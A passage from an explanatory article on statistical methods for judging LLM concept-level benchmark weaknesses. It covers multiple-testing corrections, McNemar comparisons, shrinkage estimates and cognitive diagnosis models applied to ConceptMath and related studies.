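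It is harder to say which of the ten are real weaknesses. The intervals for perimeter, volume and proportional include the model's overall 44%, so these three may not be. The first seven concepts have p-values below 5%, but that cutoff isn't strict enough for 43 tests.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/43 = 0.0012. The probability of at least one false alarm can't be more than the sum of the probabilities for each test, and 43 × 0.0012 is 5%. An evaluator who uses this limit can therefore be fairly confident that the list contains no false alarms. Only cones and spheres have p-values below the limit. Holm's procedure, a slightly less strict version, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/43, the next with 0.05/42 and so on until one is above its limit, but it keeps the same two concepts.

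The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the list, for example to 5%. It works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the $k$-th smallest of $m$ p-values the limit $k \times 0.05/m$, which is the last column of the table.
3. Find the last p-value in the order that is within its limit.
4. Keep that concept and all those before it.

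The last p-value within its limit is the sixth, for angles, so the procedure keeps six concepts. Rational number is one of them, although its p-value is slightly above its limit. This makes sense because it has the same score as cylinders and angles, and the order among the three is arbitrary. None of the 33 concepts outside the table can pass, since they all have higher scores.

The limits are based on how many low p-values would be expected by chance. If none of the 43 concepts were weak, about 0.22 of them (43 × 0.0052) would have a p-value of 0.0052 or lower. Six concepts do, so an estimated 4% of the list (0.22/6) is false alarms. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent, or related so that low p-values tend to occur together. This is a reasonable assumption here because tests on different concepts use different items.

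School testing has faced this problem for decades. Officials have used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure since 1998 when they compare many groups of pupils in NAEP, the national assessment of American schools, according to NCES's *The False Discovery Rate (FDR) Procedure*. They adopted it to detect more of the real differences between groups.

### Missed weaknesses and false alarms

Bonferroni's limit is demanding when concepts have few items. NCES's *The Bonferroni Procedure* notes that the correction is milder than it sounds, because a result must be only 2.50 standard errors from the reference value with four tests, compared with 1.96 for one. With 43 tests, the threshold is about 3.25, and a concept with 18 items passes this threshold only if the model gets at most one item right.

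Suppose the model's true accuracy on a concept is 20%, less than half its average. The chance of detecting this with 18 items depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Most items right for an alarm | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% level, no correction | 4 | 72% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, if six concepts pass | 2 | 27% |
| Bonferroni | 1 | 10% |

All three rules miss some real weaknesses, and this may have happened with LLaMA2-13B. Its average accuracy is 49% on the 37 concepts that remain after removing the six that Benjamini–Hochberg identifies as weak. If its true accuracy were 49% on each of the 37, about two would score 28% or lower by chance. Four did (probability, perimeter, volume and proportional), so some of these may be weak too, but we can't tell which from the scores.

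The choice of rule should depend on how the results will be used. A developer who wants to collect fifty more training examples for each weak concept loses little if one of the concepts turns out to be fine, and neither does an evaluator who only wants to know which concepts to test again lose much. An uncorrected list may be good enough for them, provided that nobody presents it as a list of established weaknesses. A published claim that a model can't do angles should meet a stricter test, as should a school's decision to reject a model because of one concept.

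If a false alarm costs $C_F$ and a missed weakness costs $C_M$, acting on a concept is worthwhile when the probability that it is really weak exceeds

$$\frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If missing a weakness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a concept is only a 10% probability that it is weak. A p-value is calculated by assuming that the concept is not weak, so it isn't this probability, but the formula still shows why a single significance level can't suit every purpose. Statisticians disagree about when to correct for multiple tests at all, and *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing* collects partly contradictory advice from the literature.

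Exploratory studies tend to accept more false alarms. *How Do Inorganic Students and Instructors Describe Conductivity in Solids?* made 19 comparisons between groups of chemistry students and chose the Benjamini–Hochberg correction over Bonferroni out of concern about missing real differences. Five comparisons were significant after correction. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tests image-editing models on 19 subtypes of task, several of which have 21 items or fewer. It therefore treats their order as exploratory and bases its claims on five broader categories with at least 56 items each. An evaluator with a curriculum hierarchy can do the same, but should choose the broader topics before seeing the scores, to avoid the temptation to pick the grouping that looks worst.

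The number of tests also has to include every concept that could have ended up on the list. Correcting for only the ten lowest concepts gives a Bonferroni limit of 0.005 and keeps polygons as well, but it ignores the 33 other concepts that could also have been picked. The software library *evalci* (2026) prevents this mistake by correcting for all the comparisons it runs, including those on subsets of a benchmark, not just the ones the user wants to report.

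It is less clear whether the English elementary concepts should be counted alone or with ConceptMath's three other lists. With all 214 concepts, the Bonferroni limit falls to 0.0002, and only cones has a p-value below it. Benjamini–Hochberg is less sensitive to this choice because its limits depend on the share of concepts with low p-values. If weak concepts were about as common in the other lists, it would still keep all six. *Controlling Error in Multiple Comparisons* (1994) found the same advantage using NAEP data. This advantage is a good reason to prefer Benjamini–Hochberg for concept profiles.

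### Weak compared with what

The tests above compare each concept with the model's own average, which is useful for deciding where that model has the most room to improve. But by this standard, a model that scores 40% on everything has no weak concepts, while one that scores 98% on most concepts and 80% on cylinders may have one. A list of the ten lowest concepts is even more relative, since every model has ten lowest concepts, however good it is.

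The average includes the weak concepts, which pull it down. Using the 52% average of the other 33 concepts instead would lower the p-value for volume from 0.12 to 0.03, but that average is too high because it leaves out the ten lowest scores. In the chance-only example, leaving them out raises the average from 44% to 48%. The overall average is the safer choice, though it makes the test slightly less sensitive.

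A school that wants to use a model for teaching would do better with a fixed standard, such as 60% on every concept. All ten of LLaMA2-13B's lowest-scoring concepts fall clearly below that standard under the Benjamini–Hochberg test, because a model with a true accuracy of 60% would rarely score even as low as 5 out of 18 (p = 0.006). The same volume score is strong evidence that the model isn't good enough at volume but weak evidence that it is worse at volume than at other concepts. An evaluator should choose the standard before looking at the scores and report it with the list.

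EvalTree looks for weak groups in a tree of skills. It tests every group against a fixed threshold chosen by the user, at the 5% level and without correcting for multiple tests. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't limit the overall risk of false alarms, and suggest allowing for that when choosing the threshold. For a group of 20 items on which the model's true accuracy is 40%, lowering the threshold from 40% to 30% does reduce the risk of a false alarm, from 1.6% to 0.4%. But a user can't tell from the threshold how many false alarms to expect in the whole list, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg limits their expected share. Lowering the threshold also changes what counts as weak, which should be a separate decision.

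On held-out items, accuracy on EvalTree's weak groups was also generally below the threshold, and it fell further as Zeng and colleagues lowered the threshold. This is good evidence that the lists of weak groups are mostly right, which is enough for many purposes, but it doesn't show that any particular listed group is weak.

### Comparing two models on a concept

If two models answer the same 20 cylinder items, and model A gets 15 right and model B gets 9, judging the difference requires knowing how often the models disagree as well as their scores. McNemar's test (1947) ignores the items that both models solve or both fail, because these don't show which model is better. Let $b$ be the number of items that only A solves and $c$ the number that only B solves. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor A or B, so $b$ behaves like the number of heads in $b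 + c$ tosses of a fair coin.

The table shows three ways A could get 15 items right and B 9. The p-values are two-sided because either model could have done better.

| Only A right | Only B right | Both right | Both wrong | Exact p-value | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 7 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 0.070 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.180 | 0.118 |

The scores are 75% and 45% in every row, but the difference is significant at the 5% level in the exact test only in the first row. A test that ignored the pairing would give the same p-value for all three rows. An evaluator therefore needs each model's result on every item, but many published profiles leave these results out. The exact test cannot reach significance with fewer than six disagreements, so it rarely detects a difference on a concept where both models score close to 100%.

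The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result, which makes the test less strict. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* found in simulations that the exact test detected a real difference about 3 percentage points less often than the mid-p version. With only twenty items, the gap is probably larger. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also recommends mid-p for comparing two models on 15 to 100 items. His software reports no statistics below 15 items, which would rule out several of ConceptMath's smallest Chinese concepts.

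McNemar's test also works for checking whether a new version of a model has become worse at something. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used it in *When LLMs get significantly worse* to compare models with compressed versions that take fewer resources to run. Their test was one-sided because they only wanted to detect losses. With more than 20,000 items from several benchmarks, they could detect a drop of 0.3 points in overall accuracy.

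To find a loss that affects only one benchmark, they use a "max drop" test, which would work equally well for concepts. With $b$ now the items that only the original model solves and $c$ those that only the compressed one does, it calculates

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

for each benchmark and takes the largest value. It then replaces every disagreement with a coin toss, finds the largest value again, and repeats this many times to see how often chance alone produces one at least as large. This is the chance-only baseline from the start of the section, applied to differences between models. The result depends on how finely the evaluator divides the items, while a test that pools all the disagreements gives the same answer however they are grouped.

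The two tests can disagree. One compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.11 points overall. The pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21, which is consistent with chance, but the max drop test gave 0.014. This could be a real loss on one benchmark that barely shows in the average. But Kübler and colleagues compared 17 versions, so one result like this could also be luck.

The number of tests grows quickly with the number of models, because $K$ models form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. The 19 models in ConceptMath form 171 pairs, or 7,353 comparisons on the 43 English elementary concepts. At the 5% level, up to about 370 of these would be false alarms. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that uncorrected pairwise tests can produce unstable rankings, and fits a single statistical model to all the scores instead. Most users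 will find it simpler to choose in advance the two or three models and the concepts that matter to them.

### Why the worst score is too low

Even if the lowest-scoring concept passes every test, its score probably understates how well the model does on it. A concept can come last because the model is weak on it, because the items happened to be ones the model gets wrong, or both, so the lowest score tends to reflect bad luck as well as real weakness.

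Suppose a model's true accuracy is 25% on ten concepts and 50% on the other 33, with 18 items each. The lowest-scoring concept will nearly always be one of the ten weak ones, so the evaluator is right to call it weak. But its score will average about 10%, 15 points below its true accuracy. Tested on fresh items, it would score about 25%, and the model would seem to have improved even though it hadn't changed. This regression to the mean matters to anyone who trains a model on its lowest-scoring concepts and then measures the improvement.

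Medical researchers have a similar problem when they look for groups of patients who don't benefit from a drug. In *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) simulated clinical trials with a known true effect in every group. In one set of 1,000 trials, the drug had no effect in one of 25 overlapping groups, and that group looked worst in only 51% of the trials. In another set, with 15 groups, the group with the smallest true benefit looked worst in 70%.

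The simulations also separate the effect of picking the worst-looking group from ordinary noise. For the group in which the drug had no effect, the usual estimate was correct on average, and its 95% interval contained the true value in 95% of the trials. For whichever group looked worst, the same method made patients' outlook with the drug, relative to the control treatment, seem about a third worse than it was. The interval contained the true value only 81% of the time, and 85% in the second set of simulations. The same mechanism applies to concept profiles, but these percentages don't carry over because patient groups are larger than concepts and overlap.

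The ordinary Wilson interval for LLaMA2-13B's score on cones, 0 to 18%, is therefore too narrow for a concept chosen because it scored lowest. One remedy is to widen all 43 intervals until there is a 95% chance that every one contains the true accuracy, so that they also hold for the worst concept, whichever it is. Arawjo recommends the Šidák procedure for this, which here raises the confidence level of each interval from 95% to 99.88%. The interval for cones becomes 0 to 38%, which is still below the model's average of 44%. Cones are therefore almost certainly a weak concept, but the model's true accuracy on them could be well above zero.

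A better remedy is to test the worst concepts again on new items and report only the new scores. The selection doesn't bias these scores, because the new items had no influence on which concepts were picked. A generator like the one behind *MathCAMPS* can produce new items with little effort. Otherwise someone has to write them, but twenty for each of six concepts is only 120 questions, far fewer than the 786 in the English elementary test.

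## Combining evidence across concepts and models

LLaMA2-13B solved 2 of 17 cylinder problems, or 12%, but averaged 44% across elementary mathematics. A score as low as 12% is usually partly due to bad luck. Evaluators can therefore estimate the model's true accuracy on cylinders better by combining its cylinder score with its average, which requires no new questions.

### Shrinking noisy scores

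Shrinkage moves each concept score towards a value predicted from other data, and moves it further when the concept has few items. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested a version called empirical Bayes, in which the evaluator uses the scores themselves to work out how far to move them. For a concept with score $s_k$ and predicted accuracy $f_k$, the estimate is

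$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{A}{A+v_k}\,s_k + \frac{v_k}{A+v_k}\,f_k .$$

Here $v_k$ is the variance due to having few items, and $A$ is the variance of the true accuracies around their predictions. The score gets more weight when it rests on many items and when the true accuracies differ a lot from their predictions.

For cylinders, the simplest prediction is the overall 44%. If true accuracies vary around it with a standard deviation of 15 points, $A$ is 0.15² = 0.0225. The sampling variance is 0.44 × 0.56 / 17 = 0.0145. The score therefore gets 61% of the weight, and the estimate is 0.61 × 12% + 0.39 × 44% = 24%. If the model had solved 20 of 170 problems instead, the score would get 94% of the weight and the estimate would be 14%.

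The 15 points are an assumption, which an evaluator can check by estimating $A$ as the average of $(s_k - f_k)^2 - v_k$ over all concepts, or as zero if that average is negative. For LLaMA2-13B, the ten lowest scores and the average of the other 33 imply a standard deviation of at least 11 points. If those 33 scores vary around their average as much as chance alone would make them, the standard deviation is about 15 points.

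The variance $v_k$ needs more care. Fogliato and colleagues give $s_k(1-s_k)/n_k$ as an estimate, which uses the concept's own score. For a score of 0 out of 17 this is zero, so the prediction gets no weight and shrinkage switches off exactly where the score is least believable. Using the overall accuracy for the variance, as in the example above, avoids this:

| Correct | Plain score | Estimate, variance from overall accuracy | Estimate, variance from own score |
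|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 17 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| 1 of 17 | 6% | 21% | 11% |
| 2 of 17 | 12% | 24% | 19% |
| 5 of 17 | 29% | 35% | 35% |
| 20 of 170 | 12% | 14% | 13% |

Shrinkage also corrects most of the regression to the mean that affects the lowest score in a profile. In the earlier example, the model had a true accuracy of 25% on ten concepts and 50% on the other 33, and its lowest score averaged about 10%. The shrunken estimate for the same concept averages about 29%, so it is 4 points too high instead of 15 points too low.

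To test the method on real data, Fogliato and colleagues ran four small open models on a range of benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, with the questions grouped by topic or task. They treated a model's accuracy on all the questions in a group as its true accuracy, drew samples with at least ten questions per group, and repeated this 1,000 times. On average, the method's squared error was 30% lower than that of plain scores, and its 95% intervals were 20% narrower. In most cases, the intervals contained the true accuracy more than 90% of the time, slightly short of the intended 95%.

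The gain from shrinkage would probably be smaller on a benchmark like ConceptMath. When every group had exactly 20 questions, the median reduction in squared error was 16%, about the same as from using 24 questions per concept instead of 20. The theoretical reduction in the cylinder example is 39%, but that assumes the evaluator knows how much concepts differ, which in practice must also be estimated. Shrinkage can also do slight harm. On open-ended tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests, it raised the squared error from 0.0010 to 0.0016, probably because the groups were large and the plain scores were already precise.

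The predictions in this study came from a regression that used the question text, the model's confidence in its answers, and which model was answering. Leaving out the text made little difference, so the predictions mostly reflected how good each model was in general. An evaluator can therefore probably get most of the benefit without a regression, by shrinking each concept score towards the model's own average.

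### When a weakness is real but rare

The main objection to shrinkage is that it treats an unusual concept as probably normal. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on 49 concepts and 20% on cylinders, and each concept is tested with 20 items. Because 49 concepts have the same accuracy, $A$ is small, and the cylinder score gets only 46% of the weight. The estimate for cylinders then averages 52%, 32 points too high.

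Shrinkage still does well here by the usual measure. The average squared error over all 50 concepts falls by more than half, and the typical error on the other 49 falls from 9 points to 4. But someone looking for weak concepts would much prefer the plain scores. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator who cares about only some of the groups shouldn't minimize the average error over all of them. Their intervals have a similar limitation, because they contain the true value about 95% of the time on average over the groups but could miss it nearly always for one unusual concept.

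The most practical reply is to use the two kinds of score for different purposes. Plain scores, with the corrections for multiple tests described earlier, are better for deciding whether a concept is weak. A model that averages 79% would score 4 out of 20 on a concept by chance less than once in ten million tries, so cylinders would be flagged under any of those corrections. The shrunken score is more useful for then estimating how weak a typical flagged concept is. More items also help, because they reduce the shrinkage. With 200 cylinder items, the estimate in the example would average 26%.

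Better predictions of a concept's score also help. LLaMA2-13B solved only 1 of 34 problems on cones and spheres, so a prediction based on these neighbouring concepts would pull its cylinder score down rather than up. The evaluator has to choose such groups before seeing the scores, as with broader topics. The prediction could also use other models' scores on cylinders. Statisticians can also replace the bell curve that the method assumes for differences between concepts with a distribution that allows a few extreme values, so that ordinary scores move a lot and extreme ones much less.

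Research on small groups of people suggests that how far to shrink each group's estimate towards the overall mean depends on how alike the groups are. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) simulated school assessments in which some groups had very few students, and compared a method that always shrinks strongly with one that adapts the shrinkage to the data. When the groups were alike, strong shrinkage was much more accurate. For groups of at most three students, its average error was 6.8 points, against 19.3 for the adaptive method. When the groups differed, the adaptive method was more accurate for those with more than ten students, but it was hardly more precise than plain averages. In medicine, Wolbers and colleagues cite evidence from identical late-stage drug trials that shrunken estimates for groups of patients can predict better than the usual ones.

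Shrinkage works well for a concept profile when most concepts are about equally hard for the model. If the model scores much lower on a few concepts, the profile needs either more items or the unshrunken scores next to the shrunken ones.

### When a concept score adds to the total

Educational testers have asked whether part scores, or subscores, are worth reporting at all. A pupil's geometry score may be so noisy that her score on the whole test predicts her true geometry ability better. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed guidelines based on squared error for deciding whether subscores are worth reporting.

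His criterion compares two estimates of the true subscore, which is the score the test-taker would average over many equivalent tests. One estimate uses only the observed subscore and the other only the total. For each, the tester calculates how much it reduces the squared error compared with guessing the group average for everyone. For the subscore, this reduction equals its reliability, the share of the differences between test-takers that isn't noise. The subscore adds value only if

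$$\text{reliability of the subscore} > \text{reduction in squared error from the total}.$$

*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) illustrates this with a test for prospective teachers and an imaginary candidate named Mary. She got 12 of 30 mathematics questions right, while the average was 19.4. Her total of 75 was close to the average of 78.6. Her true mathematics score is estimated at 13.1 from the subscore and 18.3 from the total. The subscore is the better guide in mathematics because its reliability is 0.85, while the corresponding figure for the total is 0.76. The total was the better guide in the other three subjects, even though each of them also had 30 questions. In science, for example, the subscore's reliability was 0.72, against 0.79 for the total.

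Many tests have no subscore with added value. In a 2010 survey by Sinharay, this was true of 16 of 25 tests. In *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?* (2010), he also used simulated data to study which properties of a test give its subscores added value. A subscore needs enough items and must measure something distinct from the rest of the test. Experts can be wrong about whether it is distinct. For a test of computer and information skills, a committee had identified seven areas of performance, but the results showed only one underlying ability, so the test reports a single score.

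Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, turned the two conditions into a formula that they derived from simulations:

$$\text{value} = 1.15 + 0.51\,r_1 - 0.67\,r_2 .$$

Here $r_1$ is the reliability of the subscore and $r_2$ is its correlation with the rest of the test after removing the effect of noise. A value above 1 means that the subscore is worth reporting. If $r_2$ is 0.9, the subscore needs a reliability of about 0.89, which is hard to reach with twenty questions. If $r_2$ is 0.7, a reliability of 0.63 is enough.

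The criterion also applies to language models when they are treated as the test-takers, but the result depends heavily on which models are included. The table shows hypothetical groups of models with an average accuracy of 50%. Within each group, the differences between the models' accuracy on a concept and the accuracy predicted from their overall performance have a standard deviation of 8 points. Noise in the total score is small enough to ignore.

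| Standard deviation of overall accuracy | Items per concept | Reliability of the concept score | Reduction in error from the total | Adds value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 20 | 0.88 | 0.91 | No |
| 25 points | 50 | 0.95 | 0.91 | Yes |
| 5 points | 20 | 0.42 | 0.28 | Yes |

When some models are far better than others, the total score already predicts most of what a concept score could show. The total predicts little among models of similar strength, so even a noisy concept score adds something. A school choosing between three similar models should test the criterion on models like those, because a large collection of weak and strong models could give the opposite answer. High reliability isn't reassuring by itself, since in the first row it mostly reflects that some models are better at everything.

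Haberman's criterion also concerns differences between test-takers, not between concepts. If every model scores 30 points lower on cylinders than on the whole test, the total predicts the cylinder scores perfectly, so the concept score adds nothing. A developer would still want to know that all these models are weak on cylinders. The average cylinder score over many models is enough to show this, and it is much more precise than any one model's score, at least for the items on the test.

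The criterion is easy to check with item-level results. *Proportional Reduction of Mean Squared Error (PRMSE) for Subscale Scores* describes a free R function that needs only a table of responses and a concept label for each item.

### Q-matrices and mastery

Shrinkage and Haberman's criterion both start from a score for each concept, so someone has already had to decide how to count items that need several concepts. A cognitive diagnosis model avoids that decision. It is a statistical model that uses all of a test-taker's answers together to estimate which concepts it has mastered. Its input, besides the answers, is a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each item and a column for each concept:

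| Item | Cylinders | Fractions |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of a cylindrical tank | 1 | 0 |
| Three quarters of 60 litres | 0 | 1 |
| Water in a cylindrical tank that is three quarters full | 1 | 1 |

The best-known version is DINA, in which a test-taker has either mastered a concept or not, and an item requires every concept marked 1. For item $j$, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \begin{cases} 1 - \text{slip}_j & \text{if the test-taker has mastered every required concept,}\\ \text{guess}_j & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

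A slip is a wrong answer despite mastery, and a guess is a right answer without it.

In the earlier example of mixed items, a language model solved 18 of 20 fraction items, 8 of 20 cylinder items and 4 of 10 items that need both. With a slip probability of 10% and a guess probability of 20% for every item, these results are over a hundred million times more likely if the language model has mastered only fractions than if it has mastered both concepts. DINA therefore attributes the failures on mixed items to a lack of mastery of cylinders rather than fractions. But it also classifies cylinders as "not mastered" at a score of 40%, just as it would at 10%.

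DINA is difficult to use with many concepts because each added concept doubles the number of possible mastery profiles, so 28 concepts allow 268 million. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) therefore updates one concept at a time instead of going through all the profiles. In a simulation with 3,000 test-takers, 2,000 items and 30 concepts, this took about seven minutes.

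*SkillEval* uses a more flexible related model, in which mastery of each skill is a number between 0 and 1 and a small neural network computes the probability of a correct answer from these numbers. The network's weights can't be negative, so higher mastery never lowers that probability. A second component predicts each item's difficulty from its text, so the model can predict answers to new items.

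### Profiles fitted to thousands of models

*SkillEval* uses the answers of 3,811 language models to 9,523 items from five benchmarks: MATH, the reasoning puzzles of BBH, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, the detective stories and other long puzzles of MuSR, and the instruction-following tasks of IFEval. GPT-4o mini listed the skills that each item requires, producing 13,276 different phrases, which a clustering program merged into 100 skills. Three annotators checked 780 pairs of a skill and an item, and accepted 83.6% of them by majority vote. They judged only whether an assigned skill was necessary, so this figure doesn't measure how often an item's labels omit a skill it requires.

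Even with this much data, many skills have few items. The average is 139 and the largest skill has 1,880, but 36% of skills have fewer than ten. Estimates for these skills depend more on what their items share with other skills and on the statistical model's assumptions.

The profiles hardly change when the researchers train the network again from a different random start. For a typical skill, the 3,811 models' mastery values from two such runs correlate at 0.96. A competing method, which describes each model by several hundred numbers without named skills, had correlations close to zero, and at most 0.43 after the best possible alignment. A usable profile needs this stability, but stability is little evidence of accuracy, because every run used the same answers and Q-matrix, including any errors in them.

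A better test is whether the profile predicts new results. On items left out of training, the masteries of a language model correlated at 0.73 with its accuracy on each skill. Some of that correlation arises because certain skills are easier for every model. The study therefore also compared models on the same skill after removing the effect of their other scores:

| What the comparison removes | Remaining correlation | With shuffled skill labels |
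|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the 5 benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | not given |

This is similar to Haberman's question. The skill estimates add some information beyond overall accuracy and the five benchmark scores, but almost none beyond accuracy on the benchmarks' 38 existing subtasks. An evaluator who has such subtasks could therefore learn about as much by counting correct answers in each, at least for the 41 skills with enough held-out items to check.

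Counting does badly, however, when a new model has answered only a few questions. The researchers kept 200 models out of training and predicted each one's score on the five benchmarks from a limited number of answers. One prediction used no answers and gave every model an average model's profile. The table shows the mean error in percentage points.

| Answers from the new model | Simple count | Fitted profile, random items | Fitted profile, chosen items |
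|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 21.7 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| 500 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

With up to 100 answers, the simple count was worse than the prediction that ignored the new model. As with shrinkage, the reason is that models differ from the average by about 10 points, and a count based on a handful of items has a larger error than that. The comparison puts counting at a disadvantage, since 100 random items include only about six from IFEval. Shrinking the counts towards the average, which the study didn't try, might well have closed much of the gap. Still, the result is strong evidence that an evaluator with few answers shouldn't rely on them alone.

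The last column shows the effect of choosing each item based on the answers so far. The program tends to choose items that involve several skills and that the new model has about an even chance of solving. Twenty chosen items estimated benchmark scores as accurately as 100 random ones. Skill profiles need more answers. After 100 chosen items, the estimates for a skill correlated at 0.53 on average with estimates from all 7,618 available answers.

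Part of the advantage comes from correlations between skills. Of the 55 models that had mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls, 52 had also mastered divisibility rules, so a model's success on dice problems is evidence that it knows divisibility rules, even if it wasn't tested on them. Such links don't show that one skill depends on the other, and many disappear when the cut-off for mastery changes. The study found 304 direct links with its usual cut-off, but only 29 of them also appeared with both a lower and a higher one.

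Evaluators can also pool many models to answer questions that they couldn't answer from any single profile. The researchers compared 81 pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after it was trained to follow instructions. After a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests, 14 skills had changed significantly. Eleven of them improved, mostly skills in following instructions.

The profiles can also help choose which model should answer each question. A program that picked the model with the best predicted chance of success got 65.7% of questions right, compared with 61.6% for always using the strongest model. But the method needs training data from similar tests. When the researchers left MuSR and IFEval out of training, the program's choices on IFEval were slightly worse than random.

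### Too few items for a diagnosis

The other studies that fit diagnosis models to language models have less data. *From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced FinCDM, which diagnoses language models on 70 concepts from the Chinese accounting exam.

| | Language models | Items | Skills or concepts | Items for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SkillEval* | 3,811 | 9,523 | 100 | 139 on average, under 10 for 36% |
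| Liu and colleagues | 2,765 | 903 | 28 | about 32, at least 10 |
| Kuang and colleagues | 30 | 210 | 70 | 3 |

Experts wrote the accounting questions and agreed closely on their labels, so the Q-matrix is probably good. But three questions are too few for a diagnosis. According to the Wilson interval, a model that fails all three could still have a true accuracy as high as 56%. FinCDM can also use evidence from other concepts and models, but with only 30 models, this evidence is limited.

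Its mastery counts are also hard to reconcile with the models' accuracy. GLM4 answered 63% of the questions correctly and had mastered 40 of the 70 concepts, while Doubao-1.5-Pro-256k answered 84% correctly and had mastered 34. If mastery means solving all three questions on a concept, GLM4 would have needed 120 of its roughly 132 correct answers for those 40 concepts, leaving about 12 for the other 90 questions. If its correct answers were spread at random, it would have solved all three questions for about 18 concepts. This suggests that the mastery counts partly reflect the method.

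Kuang and colleagues report that FinCDM reproduces 94% of the answers, far more than two alternatives do. However, they had fitted it to those same answers, and a flexible method can reproduce data without being able to predict anything new. They also checked two concepts that Claude 3.5 hadn't mastered according to FinCDM. Claude 3.5 had failed all six questions on them, and five auditing experts largely agreed about which concepts those questions tested. But counting the correct answers would have identified the same two concepts.

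### Where the Q-matrix comes from

Liu, Xu and Gu derived their Q-matrix from the text of the hardest problems in MATH. They clustered embeddings of the problems and their solutions, much as EvalTree does with skill phrases, and used the 28 resulting clusters as concepts. Each problem started with one concept. The fitting procedure could then add or change concepts based on the answers of 2,765 models, though it favoured the original labels.

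Some of the changes make sense. For example, one problem asks for the smallest distance between a parabola and the origin, and its original label was the range of functions. The procedure added solving equations, which the solution requires. This is useful for finding concepts that a text-based tagger has missed, because the evidence comes from which models fail together.

The fitted masteries are less trustworthy than the labels. On average, a model that had mastered every concept a problem required had only a 53% chance of solving it, compared with 15% for a model that had not. A model's average mastery correlated at 0.96 with its accuracy, which shows only that the method can distinguish strong models from weak ones. In a simulation of roughly the same size and difficulty, where DINA's assumptions held exactly, 98% of individual mastery judgements were right, but only 61% of test-takers'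 profiles were completely correct. Real language models probably fit those assumptions less well.

A school curriculum would give the columns of the Q-matrix a clearer meaning. Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj (2026), in *Curriculum Brain*, used language models to extract concepts and skills from the curriculum of CBSE, a national school board in India. The result covers 223 mathematics and science chapters, with 3,769 concepts and 7,145 concept-skill pairs. Each chapter cost about $1.19 in model use, not counting the time people spent on review.

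This is only half of a Q-matrix, with columns for skills but no rows for questions. Tamboli and colleagues haven't yet mapped any questions to the skills or fitted a diagnosis model. An evaluator would still have to tag the items, which introduces errors. The checks on the skills were also mostly internal. They compared the output with rules and textbook summaries from the same system, and none used an outside expert's list as a reference.

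The curriculum is also too detailed for DINA. A typical chapter has 31 skills, which allow over two billion mastery profiles. Prerequisites could reduce this number. If pupils had to master the 31 skills in a fixed order, only 32 profiles would be possible. The dataset includes prerequisites, but nobody has checked whether they are correct, and in 99 pairs of concepts, each concept is listed as a prerequisite of the other. It is also doubtful whether language models learn in the order that a curriculum prescribes, since the best model in the study by Cui and colleagues often failed easier questions after solving the advanced ones that build on them.

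A more basic obstacle to pooling evidence is that the dataset assigns each skill to a single chapter. If pupils practise the same skill in grades 4 and 6, it appears twice, usually in different words, and the dataset doesn't link the two entries. An evaluator would have to merge such duplicates first. Otherwise, each entry would get a separate score based on few questions, and that score would be noisy.

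## What a low concept score does and does not say about the model

A model that scores 30% on cylinders may still know how to work out a cylinder's volume, even if the items are about cylinders and the score is too low to be bad luck. The prompt may have discouraged the model from working through the problem, the grading program may have marked correct answers wrong, or the items may be so hard that every model fails them. An evaluator can check each of these explanations, often without writing new items.

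### The prompt

Wu and colleagues tested every model on ConceptMath with three prompts. The first contained only the question, the second also told the model to reason step by step, and the third added five worked examples. The choice made an enormous difference to some models, including Qwen-14B, an early open model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Model | Items | Plain | Step by step | Worked examples |
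|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | Chinese middle school | 22.9% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Chinese middle school | 33.3% | 35.4% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4 | Chinese middle school | 63.8% | 64.3% | 66.6% |
| LLaMA2-13B | English elementary school | 44.0% | 49.8% | 47.1% |
| LLaMA2-70B | English elementary school | 56.1% | 60.3% | 30.5% |

On the Chinese items, Qwen-14B scores 10 points below LLaMA2-13B with the plain prompt but 23 points above it with the step-by-step prompt. The published charts of concept scores use only the plain prompt, so they make Qwen-14B look weak on many concepts that it could probably handle. The paper gives only totals for the other two prompts, so readers can't tell which concepts these are.

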